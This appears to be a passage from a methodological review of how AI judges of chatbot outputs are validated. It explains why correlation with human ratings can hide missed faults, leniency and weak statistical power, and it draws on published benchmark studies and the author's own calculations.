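*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to eight automatic evaluations of language models. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. In AlpacaEval, the best known of the eight, an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is how often the model wins. According to the paper, over 90% of recent work on training models from preferences reports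 results only from AlpacaEval.

For each evaluation, Xu and colleagues calculated τ over all pairs of models, and again over pairs that differed by no more than a typical published improvement. This was 0.5 points for MT-bench and 2 points for the others:

| Evaluation | τ, all pairs | τ, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |
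| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 |
| MT-bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.583 | −0.140 |

The eighth evaluation, WildBench, had a τ of 0.824 over all pairs but too few close pairs for this comparison. If ties are ignored, the length-controlled AlpacaEval's τ of 0.869 means that it orders 93% of all pairs as the human votes do. Its τ of 0.196 for close pairs means that it orders about 60% of them as the human votes do, compared with 50% for guessing (own calculation).

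Changing the reference model didn't fix this. A very strong reference beats two weaker models almost every time, so both get win rates near zero and the judge can't rank them. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval with 20 references, grouped into four levels of ability. At every level, the average τ was at least 0.70 over all pairs and below 0.14 for pairs within two points.

Some of the drop is unavoidable. The method selects pairs that the evaluation scored as nearly equal, and even a good judge should be unsure about those. Human votes are also less decisive when two models are about equally good, and the authors acknowledge recent doubts about Chatbot Arena's reliability. There can also be too few pairs for a precise estimate. In a separate analysis of WildBench's main score, τ fell from 0.900 to 0.455 for models within two points of each other. The published scores contain only 11 such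 pairs, and WildBench ordered eight of them correctly (own calculation). The exact values for close pairs are therefore uncertain, but a developer who reports a two-point gain still has little evidence that people would prefer the new model.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a judge to choose among several answers to the same prompt, which is called best-of-N selection. The judge then has to compare answers within a prompt, but its overall correlation with human ratings also rises if it gives higher scores on prompts that tend to get good answers.

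Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The study compared these scores with reference scores released with the answers, but it does not describe the reference scores as human ratings. The results are therefore evidence about how overall correlations behave, not about how well GPT-5 agrees with people.

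Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but the correlation fell to only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. On average, its picks achieved 21% of the gain in quality over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved.

The formula for pooled data shows why the overall correlation was so much higher. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt part therefore contributed only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. A judge that was like GPT-5 but couldn't choose between answers to the same prompt would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41 (own calculation).

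Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, its pick is random and has an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

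The main analysis left out the dataset's fifth answer to each prompt, which was deliberately unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, but GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four answers. A few obviously bad answers in a benchmark can therefore make an ordinary judge look excellent.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts:

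| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It still ranked the five judges in the same order as the share of the possible gain each judge achieved, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. In this test, the overall correlation was useful for deciding which judge to use, though it was a poor guide to how well that judge could choose.

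### Items on which people disagree

A dataset can also mix items that have clear answers with items that people dispute. Researchers often compare how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with one another, and the proportion of disputed items can determine which agreement looks higher.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, studied this with MNLI, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Five people had labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each pair 20 times, and its most common answer counted. The results below use Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

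| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | People with one another | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with one another. But it contradicted them on 11% of the pairs where all five people gave the same answer. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in people's preferences between chatbot answers.

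The human figures in the lower rows follow from how the researchers sorted the items. Agreement must be 1.00 on pairs chosen because everyone agreed. When five people split three to two, two of them picked at random agree only 40% of the time, which is close to chance for three labels. The judge's 0.83 on the clear items is therefore the useful result, because there is little doubt about what people think of those items.

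A simulation by Elangovan and colleagues shows why items on which people disagree can make any judge look better than it is. They gave each item two artificial human labels and added a third labeller that answered at random. Suppose the labels are "yes" and "no". When the two people disagree, the random labeller always matches one of them, so it agrees with each person half of the time on average, while the two people never agree with each other. When the two people agree, the random labeller matches them only half of the time, so its poor performance is visible.

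Claude still did better than chance on the disputed MNLI pairs. Its alpha with the majority label was 0.37, while a random labeller's would be about 0. But the gap between 0.37 and the human figure of 0.04 doesn't show that Claude understood those pairs better than people did.

The overall comparison also favours the judge because it compares individual people with one another but compares the judge with a majority, which cancels out some individual mistakes. Suppose every person and the judge give the right yes/no answer 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two people will then agree on 82% of items, but the judge will agree with a majority of five people on 89% (own calculation), so it will seem better than the people even though it is equally accurate.

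The study of business advice compares the judge's correlation with the average of the 16 experts (0.715) to the average correlation between pairs of experts (0.158). A fairer benchmark is the correlation between one expert and the average of the other 15, which would be about 0.34 if all the experts were equally reliable (own calculation). The judge still does better than this, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

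## What errors do AI judges make when they look for faults in dialogue?

A judge that raises few false alarms can correlate highly with human ratings even if it misses most faults. In published tests, judges often miss subtle faults, such as a lack of common sense, and some also raise many false alarms. Which error is more common depends on the model, the kind of fault and the prompt.

### Small judges with precise flags and many misses

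For *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4 assess more than 120,000 replies from 10,000 SODA dialogues. GPT-4 found no problem in 74.6% of the replies and gave 80.7% of them the top score. The most common problems were incoherence (6.9%) and lack of engagement (6.5%). The unengaging replies were mostly vague ones such as "ok" or "sure".

The researchers then tested small open models as judges, with GPT-4's labels as the reference. The models rated good replies correctly, and most of the problems they flagged were real, but they missed many others, especially incoherence, lapses of common sense and lack of engagement. The researchers also read the models' explanations and accepted one only if it mentioned every problem in the reply. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave an acceptable explanation for 27% of the replies with problems. Training it on GPT-4's labels raised this to 49% and increased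 its Spearman correlation with GPT-4's scores from 0.30 to 0.59.

### Why checking a judge's labels reveals little about its misses

These results treat GPT-4's labels as correct. To check the labels, the researchers had three people review each of 200 replies alongside GPT-4's verdicts. On average, the reviewers accepted 86% of the verdicts.

The 86% does not separate false alarms from misses. People rejected 14% of the 200 verdicts, or 28. Suppose GPT-4 had flagged 50 of the 200 replies, about the same share as in the full dataset. It missed nothing if all 28 errors were false alarms, but if all 28 were misses, it found only 50 of 78 faulty replies, a recall of 0.64 (own calculation).

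People may also overlook a fault that the judge has not pointed out. In a separate test, five people graded 100 replies, first on their own and then with GPT-4's list of problems. They changed their grades only where GPT-4 had found a problem, and usually lowered them. The correlation between their grades and GPT-4's scores rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that such lists could help annotators notice more faults. But some annotators may have deferred to GPT-4, and the lists could not help them find faults that GPT-4 had missed.

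Some newer datasets avoid unflagged items. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of AI agents, people reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. This saved them from searching the other runs, but the paper acknowledges that the design favours precision over recall.

### Twelve judges on 600 dialogues

People did this for MEDAL, a benchmark that Mendonça and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Language models played both the users and the chatbots. Faults were rare. GPT-4.1 gave the top grade to over 80% of the dialogues in every language except German, where the figure was 70%. A random sample would therefore have contained few examples of each fault.

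The researchers chose 100 dialogues each in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. They first removed dialogues that were hard to understand because the chatbot had mixed languages, since a simple program can detect that. Next, they took one faultless, top-rated dialogue for each pairing of simulated user and chatbot. They then repeatedly added dialogues with different faults, choosing ones that evened out the overall grades and the number of dialogues per chatbot.

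Ten annotators with training in linguistics or computational linguistics marked which of eight faults each dialogue contained and graded it from 1 to 5. In one French dialogue, a user has spilled coffee on a keyboard, and the chatbot suggests removing it with a spatula or a bread knife. The annotator marked this as a lack of common sense and gave the dialogue a 3.

Twelve judges received the same guidelines. They came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen), and included GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers calculated one F1 score for faulty dialogues and another for sound ones. F1 combines precision and recall:

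F1 (faulty) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 (sound) = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false alarms + misses)

On sound dialogues, every judge's F1 was comparable to the human annotators' F1, which the researchers calculated by comparing one annotator with another. On faulty dialogues, the judges came close to the annotators only for repetition and for the more objective faults, such as factual errors. For lack of empathy and lack of common sense, even the top models had an F1 below 0.4. A judge with an F1 of 0.4 and equal precision and recall would miss 60% of the faults, and 60% of its flags would be wrong.

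The judges' good results on sound dialogues are weak evidence of skill, and so is their accuracy, which is often above 85%. If 10% of dialogues lack empathy, a judge that flags no dialogues has an F1 of 0.95 for the sound dialogues, an F1 of 0 for the faulty ones and an accuracy of 90% (own calculation).

Compared with people, the judges' main weakness for most faults was low recall, meaning they missed many of the faults present. Their precision was also only moderate, so caution alone doesn't explain the misses. The number of dialogues flagged varied widely, from three for one combination of judge and fault to more than 150 for another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally did better than other models because they missed fewer faults, but there was little difference between the two kinds among OpenAI's models.

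Mendonça and colleagues suggest that the judges' low scores on empathy partly reflect its subjectivity, but human disagreement cannot fully explain why the judges found lack of empathy and lack of common sense so hard to detect. The annotators agreed with one another more on both faults than on repetition, where the judges did better. Across the four languages with two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.45 for lack of empathy, 0.56 for lack of common sense and 0.34 for repetition (own calculation).

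### The highest correlation and the highest recall

For overall quality, o3 had the highest Pearson correlation with the human grades (0.49) and DeepSeek-V3 the lowest (0.32). A developer who chose by correlation would have picked o3, although GPT-4.1 had the highest overall recall and so was the better choice for finding as many faults as possible. GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.48, and its difference from o3's is too small to mean much, since the usual 95% interval for o3 runs from about 0.43 to 0.55 (own calculation).

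GPT-4.1's recall is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used its own flags to determine which faulty dialogues to look for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dialogues are faulty and a judge flags 50 of them, along with 50 sound ones, so its recall is 0.50. A benchmark of 50 dialogues that the judge flagged and 50 that it passed would contain, on average, 25 faulty dialogues from the first group and fewer than three from the second. If the judge gives the same answers again, its recall on the benchmark will be about 0.90 (own calculation).

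Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that the faults GPT-4.1 found may be the easiest ones. If so, the other judges' recall is probably too high as well. They also point out that the simulated users rarely complained about a chatbot's mistakes, and that complaints would have helped the judges notice those mistakes. This could make recall too low.

Some faults were too rare for precise estimates, even after the deliberate search for them. The researchers left out confidence intervals for the annotators' agreement because 100 dialogues per language contained too few positive examples. The judges' F1 scores for faulty dialogues in each language depend on the same few examples.

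### The direction of the errors depends on the fault

An older experiment gives precision and recall for each fault. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, tested GPT-3.5 on 1,634 chatbot replies from conversations with university students. Two people had labelled every reply for nine behaviours, and GPT-3.5 judged one behaviour at a time. Eight of the nine were faults:

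| Fault | Flagged by humans | Flagged by GPT-3.5 | Recall | Precision | Phi (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user | 170 | 696 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Irrelevant | 261 | 543 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Incorrect fact | 122 | 146 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Lacks empathy | 231 | 396 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Contradicts itself | 101 | 250 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Repetitive | 129 | 148 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
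| Lacks common sense | 333 | 219 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Contradicts the user | 151 | 79 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5 flagged four times as many replies as people did for ignoring the user, but only about half as many for contradicting the user. It caught 63% of the replies that people flagged for ignoring the user and 14% of those they flagged for contradicting the user, yet its correlation with the human ratings (phi) was 0.14 for both faults.

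Accuracy was even more misleading. It was 60% for ignoring the user and 88.5% for contradicting the user, even though the judge usually missed contradictions. A program that flagged nothing would have scored about 90% and 91% respectively (own calculation).

For each behaviour, Finch and colleagues read GPT-3.5's reasoning in 40 cases where it disagreed with people. The most common cause, at 23%, was a poor grasp of ordinary human experience. In one dialogue, a user had no trip planned, and the chatbot wished them a wonderful trip. GPT-3.5 accepted the reply because it was polite. In another 14% of cases, GPT-3.5 failed to account for something from earlier in the conversation. For example, one user mentioned a younger brother, and the chatbot later asked whether they were older than their brother. GPT-3.5 did not count the question as repetitive.

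Other mistakes led to false alarms. After a user said only "Hi!", a chatbot asked whether they were dating anyone, and GPT-3.5 called the question irrelevant to the greeting. GPT-3.5 also confused common sense with specialist knowledge, for example when it flagged a false statement about the size of a student dormitory.

### Judges that accept almost everything

AI judges showed a stronger tendency to miss faults in a study outside dialogue. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to give feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then to judge one another's feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong correction or referred to code that did not exist.

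Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback is the fault to be detected, their false-alarm rate was below 4% and their recall was typically below 25%. Jain and colleagues call this tendency to accept invalid feedback agreeableness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

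The published rates show how common measures would compare Gemini with a typical judge that rejected exactly 25% of the invalid feedback and accepted 96% of the valid feedback (own calculation):

| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Phi | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Gemini finds more than twice as many faults, but phi is almost the same and accuracy is lower.

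A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because the judges shared a tendency to accept it. Rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges opposed raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The study covers a single task and does not test whether the finding holds for others.

### How examples in the prompt can make a judge lenient

The same judge can also become more lenient when only its prompt changes. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used the small model Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. The prompt contained four worked examples, each labelled "yes" for acceptable or "no" for unacceptable. The researchers changed only these examples and used the same 200 test answers each time.

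When three of the four examples were "yes", the judge accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset, compared with 56.5% for people. In a second dataset it accepted 83%, compared with 63.5% for people. But when three of the examples were "no", the judge's acceptance rate stayed within two percentage points of the human rate.

The published counts for the first dataset, in which people rejected 87 answers and accepted 113, give these results (own calculation):

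| "Yes" examples | Bad answers found (of 87) | False alarms (of 113) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 54 | 30 | 0.36 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 47 | 42 | 0.17 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 54 | 36 | 0.30 |
| 3 of 4 | 21 | 7 | 0.26 |

With mostly "yes" examples, the judge found fewer than half as many bad answers as with the first balanced set, but its phi was higher because it raised far fewer false alarms. The second dataset shows the same reversal, with phi values of 0.24 and 0.21 (own calculation). A developer who compared these two prompts by correlation would choose the one with which the judge missed 66 of the 87 bad answers.

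Ahmad and colleagues think the model leans towards "yes", so "yes" examples strengthen that tendency while "no" examples first have to overcome it. They did not measure this directly. The only set they tested with mostly "yes" examples also had a different mix of question types. The result may not apply to larger judges or to dialogue. But developers often pick good answers as examples, so it is worth checking whether a prompt contains enough bad ones.

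### Replies made bad on purpose

Researchers can also look for misses by creating faults instead of searching for them. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, made 20 bad replies for each conversation in two datasets. Some began with a stray label such as "teacher:", and others scrambled the words, repeated the previous line or said only "I don't know". The researchers then measured how often a judge failed to score the original reply above the bad one.

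They used GPT-4o with two scoring methods. Direct scoring takes the number the model gives, from 1 to 5. Weighted scoring averages the five possible numbers according to the probability the model assigns to each. On DailyDialog, the results were:

| | Direct scoring | Weighted scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ with human ratings | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Failures, all bad replies | 10% | 3% |
| Failures, stray labels | 27% | 3% |

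Direct scoring correlated slightly better with human ratings than weighted scoring did, but it failed about three times as often. Vasselli and colleagues attribute direct scoring's trouble with stray labels to frequent ties, which weighted scoring mostly avoids. On Topical-Chat, each method failed only about 1% of the time.

These failure rates do not estimate how often a judge misses ordinary faults, because modern chatbots rarely scramble their words, and a correct reply that starts with "teacher:" is only slightly worse than the same reply without it. The test does show that two judges with similar correlations can have different weaknesses, which ordinary test data may not reveal.

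### Faults that a judge notices but does not report

A miss can also come from the system around the judge. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's chatbot, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People who read 100 test conversations found 23 distinct defects, but the automatic quality check passed all 100.

In a larger set of 220 conversations, however, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But the scoring guide had only three categories: the user's intent, brand voice and personalization. The judge recorded 113 of the 114 problems under brand voice. The quality check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

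The zero recall is therefore weak evidence of what the language model could detect. The number of notes the judge wrote does not give its recall either, because some of them may have been false alarms. Zero recall is still the figure that matters to customers, since none of the judge's warnings stopped a faulty version. Zhang and colleagues report that the system did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than on faults that depended on several turns.

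### Evidence from newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of MEDAL with the latest models. Tests on other tasks suggest that one-sided errors remain but differ in direction between models.

*aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of the psychological safety of chatbots, compared several judges with a psychologist on 173 items. The published rates and error counts imply that the psychologist flagged 12 of them. GPT-5 found nine of the 12 and raised five false alarms, while Claude found ten and raised 15. Phi is 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.53 for Claude (own calculation). As in the SODA experiment, the judge with the higher recall had the lower correlation, and the difference in recall was only one item. Unlike in that experiment, both judges found most of the faults.

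In the same study, the combined scores of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini still agreed poorly with the psychologist's scores for empathy, with an intraclass correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.69 for respecting boundaries. These results depend on one psychologist's judgement.

Other studies found more misses than false alarms. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), people recorded over three times as many safety events in telecom conversations as GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 did. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots' answers respect human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar had more misses than false alarms. For Fanar, the ratio reached about 20 to 1. ChatGPT had more false alarms than misses.

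The latest models also differ in the errors they make. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested judges on 30 failed runs by AI agents and ten decoys. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged none of the decoys but found no mistake in more than a third of the failed runs. The GPT-6 judges flagged more decoys but missed mistakes in fewer of the failed runs. A human annotator flagged one decoy and found no mistake in seven of the failed runs.

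A few recent results are much better. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.97 when deciding whether a conversation passed or failed, slightly above the human figure of 0.94. But the test had only 37 conversations. If most of them passed and "pass" was the positive class, a judge that passed every conversation would also have had a high F1.

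High agreement can also come from easy decisions. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers about mental health. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the decisions and GPT-6.1 Sol on 89%. Most of these decisions were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Only 58 of the 612 decisions with a clinician majority were about how well the chatbot met a criterion that did apply, and on those Claude's agreement with the clinicians had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66.

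## When is correlation the right measure?

Correlation is a much better guide to how well a judge can compare two chatbots than to how well it can find faulty dialogues. A judge that misses most faults is a poor tool for finding them, however high its correlation. But developers who want to know which of two chatbots produces more incoherent dialogues need an accurate comparison of the two rates, not a list of the faulty dialogues.

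### Strict raters can still be consistent

Researchers first argued for correlation when comparing human raters with one another. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers from text generation conferences. Only 24 reported how well their human raters agreed, and most of the reported values fell below 0.67, the minimum that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff set for usable data.

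Amidei and colleagues argue that this standard is too strict for judgements of language. Two people can reasonably differ about how fluent a text is, and if one is consistently harsher, each person's ratings still predict the other's. Krippendorff had rejected correlation because it tests whether ratings follow any line Y = a + bX, while agreement requires Y = X. Amidei and colleagues consider the looser test useful because a and b account for differences in how harsh people are and how they use the scale.

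One example is Flickr-8k, a dataset in which three experts graded 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.52, but a correlation coefficient called gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically gave higher grades than the first, and the third higher than the second.

However, gamma overstates how well raters agree. Like Kendall's τ, it compares how two raters order pairs of items, but it leaves out every pair that either rater scored as equal. With yes/no labels, it reaches 1 whenever all the disagreements go in the same direction, as they do when a consistently lenient rater misses faults but raises no false alarms. On the 100 SODA dialogues, gamma would be 0.62 for GPT-4 and 1 for GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 missed 11 of the 12 incoherent dialogues (own calculation).

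Amidei and colleagues recommend using correlation and agreement together. There is also a reason to trust consistency less in a machine than in a person. Elangovan and colleagues point out that agreement coefficients were designed for human raters, whose errors are often random, whereas a machine tends to repeat its errors. In their test on sentence pairs, Claude's 20 sets of labels agreed with one another at 0.96, but its most common labels agreed with the human majority at only 0.72.

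### When does leniency do harm?

Constant leniency does no harm if a developer only ranks chatbots by their average scores, because every chatbot gets the same bonus. But it can cause errors when the developer applies a fixed cut-off. Suppose people rate ten dialogues 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and a judge rates each one a point higher. The correlation is 1, but if the developer rejects every dialogue rated 2 or lower, the human ratings lead to three rejections and the judge's to only one. Raising the judge's cut-off to 3 would fix this, but the developer needs some human ratings to know that.

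Leniency also does harm when it varies between the systems being compared. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) found systematic differences in how machine translation metrics treated different systems. A high correlation does not rule out such differences.

A high correlation can make a judge's bias towards one chatbot more misleading, because a small bias is more likely to look statistically significant when the judge adds little random noise. In simulations by Arawjo, biased judges with graded scores produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. For yes/no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false finding about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

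### Why phi measures statistical power

If a judge treats both chatbots alike, phi shows exactly how much information its labels provide about the difference between them. Suppose a developer collects n dialogues from each chatbot. The fault shares differ by a small amount d and average p. If people label the dialogues, the expected difference divided by its standard error is

z(people) = d / √( 2p(1 − p)/n )

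A larger z makes the difference easier to distinguish from chance. If a judge labels the dialogues instead, the expected difference shrinks to J × d, and the noise depends on the judge's flag rate, q:

z(judge) = J × d / √( 2q(1 − q)/n )

Dividing the second by the first gives

z(judge) / z(people) = J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)) = φ

The right-hand side is the formula for φ. Because z grows with the square root of n, the judge needs 1/φ² times as many dialogues as people do to detect the same difference. That is 13.5 times as many for GPT-3.5 and 36 times for GPT-4 (own calculation).

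For example, suppose 14% of one chatbot's dialogues are incoherent and 10% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a developer would need roughly these numbers (own calculation):

| Who labels the dialogues | Difference in flag rates | Dialogues per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 points | 1,000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.33 points | 14,000 |
| GPT-4 | 0.48 points | 38,000 |

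GPT-4 preserves more of the difference, but it needs almost three times as many dialogues as GPT-3.5. GPT-4's false alarm count varies by chance between samples, which hides the small difference in hits.

J alone therefore does not show which judge needs fewer dialogues to detect a difference. Collot and colleagues tested balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order as J, by simulating how well the judge it selected would rank five models. Balanced accuracy did better than accuracy, F1 and the average of the two classes' F1 scores, but they did not compare it with phi.

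A judge that needs more dialogues may still be acceptable if it is cheap. If GPT-3.5 can label a dialogue for less than 1/13.5 of what a person charges, it can provide the same evidence for less money, ignoring the cost of collecting the dialogues.

Published calculations fit the formula. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) calculated the smallest difference between two systems that yes/no ratings can detect. It is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 human ratings and 10.9 with 1,000 ratings from a metric that is right 70% of the time. If half of the outputs are adequate, that metric has a phi of 0.4, so the formula predicts 4.3/0.4, or about 10.8 points (own calculation).

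Medical researchers face the same loss of power when a program reads patients' records to determine the outcome of a trial. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial of 2,512 people that could detect a difference as small as 5.4 points if the program made no errors. If the program has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the smallest detectable difference rises but stays below 10 points. An estimate based on phi is about 9.3 points (own calculation).

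### What the power result assumes

The calculation uses one flag rate for both chatbots, so it is accurate only for small differences. It also assumes that faults are as common in the new dialogues as in the dataset used to calculate phi.

The most important assumption is that the judge has the same error rates on both chatbots. Suppose 12% of each chatbot's dialogues are incoherent and the judge's recall is the same for both, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the first chatbot's coherent dialogues and 8% of the second's. The measured rates of incoherence will differ by 2.6 points even though the true rates are equal (own calculation). Adding dialogues makes this false difference look more certain.

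Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis also needs this assumption, and that judges may break it by favouring models related to themselves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the assumption fails, a judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades models on yes/no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and every model answers correctly whenever the judge does. The better models also answer correctly on some questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those answers as errors, so the better models get lower scores.

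In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the ranking based on its answers was very different from the true one.

A judge can agree with people on most outputs and still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with them on 90% of each model's outputs, it could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is reliable only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

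### Combining a judge with human labels

A developer can avoid assuming equal error rates by having people label a random sample of each chatbot's dialogues and correcting the judge with prediction-powered inference:

estimated fault share = judge's flag rate on the other dialogues + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

If the judge's labels are closely related to the human ones, the differences in the second term vary little, so even a small sample gives a precise correction. If the relation is weak, the correction can add more noise than the judge's labels remove, so an improved version gives those labels less weight when they are less informative.

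Dorner and colleagues prove that the correlation limits the benefit. With yes/no labels, n human labels plus any number of judge labels can be worth at most

n / (1 − φ²)

human labels. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the labels and not the content of the dialogues. More judge labels cannot overcome it, because the developer still has to estimate the judge's bias from the human sample. For 100 human labels, the limits are (own calculation):

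| Phi | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.17 (GPT-4 on SODA) | 103 |
| 0.27 (GPT-3.5 on SODA) | 108 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.71 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

Kim uses the same relation to plan studies. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and the squared correlation is 0.70, 65 human ratings are enough when the judge rates 2,000 items. The study would still need at least 60 human ratings however many items the judge rated. With the SODA judges, the minimum would be about 185 for GPT-3.5 and 195 for GPT-4 (own calculation).

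The relevant correlation is with the ratings of the people whose judgments the developer wants to estimate. By the same formula, the judge that Narayanan compared with experts and crowdworkers could make 100 expert ratings worth up to about 143, but would add almost nothing to 100 crowdworker ratings (own calculation). A larger judge would not necessarily help. Across six models from the same family, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

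### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers most need help evaluating the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for this case. If the judge is right at least half the time but makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging, φ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

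An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are faulty and the judge also makes 50 mistakes. Its usefulness depends on which mistakes it makes (own calculation):

| Judge's mistakes | Flags | φ² | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 100, half of them correct | 0.47 | 190 |
| 25 false alarms, 25 misses | 50, half of them correct | 0.22 | 129 |
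| 50 misses | None | Undefined | 100 |

All three judges are right 95% of the time, but the last one provides no information. When faults are rare and the total number of mistakes is fixed, false alarms lower phi less than misses do.

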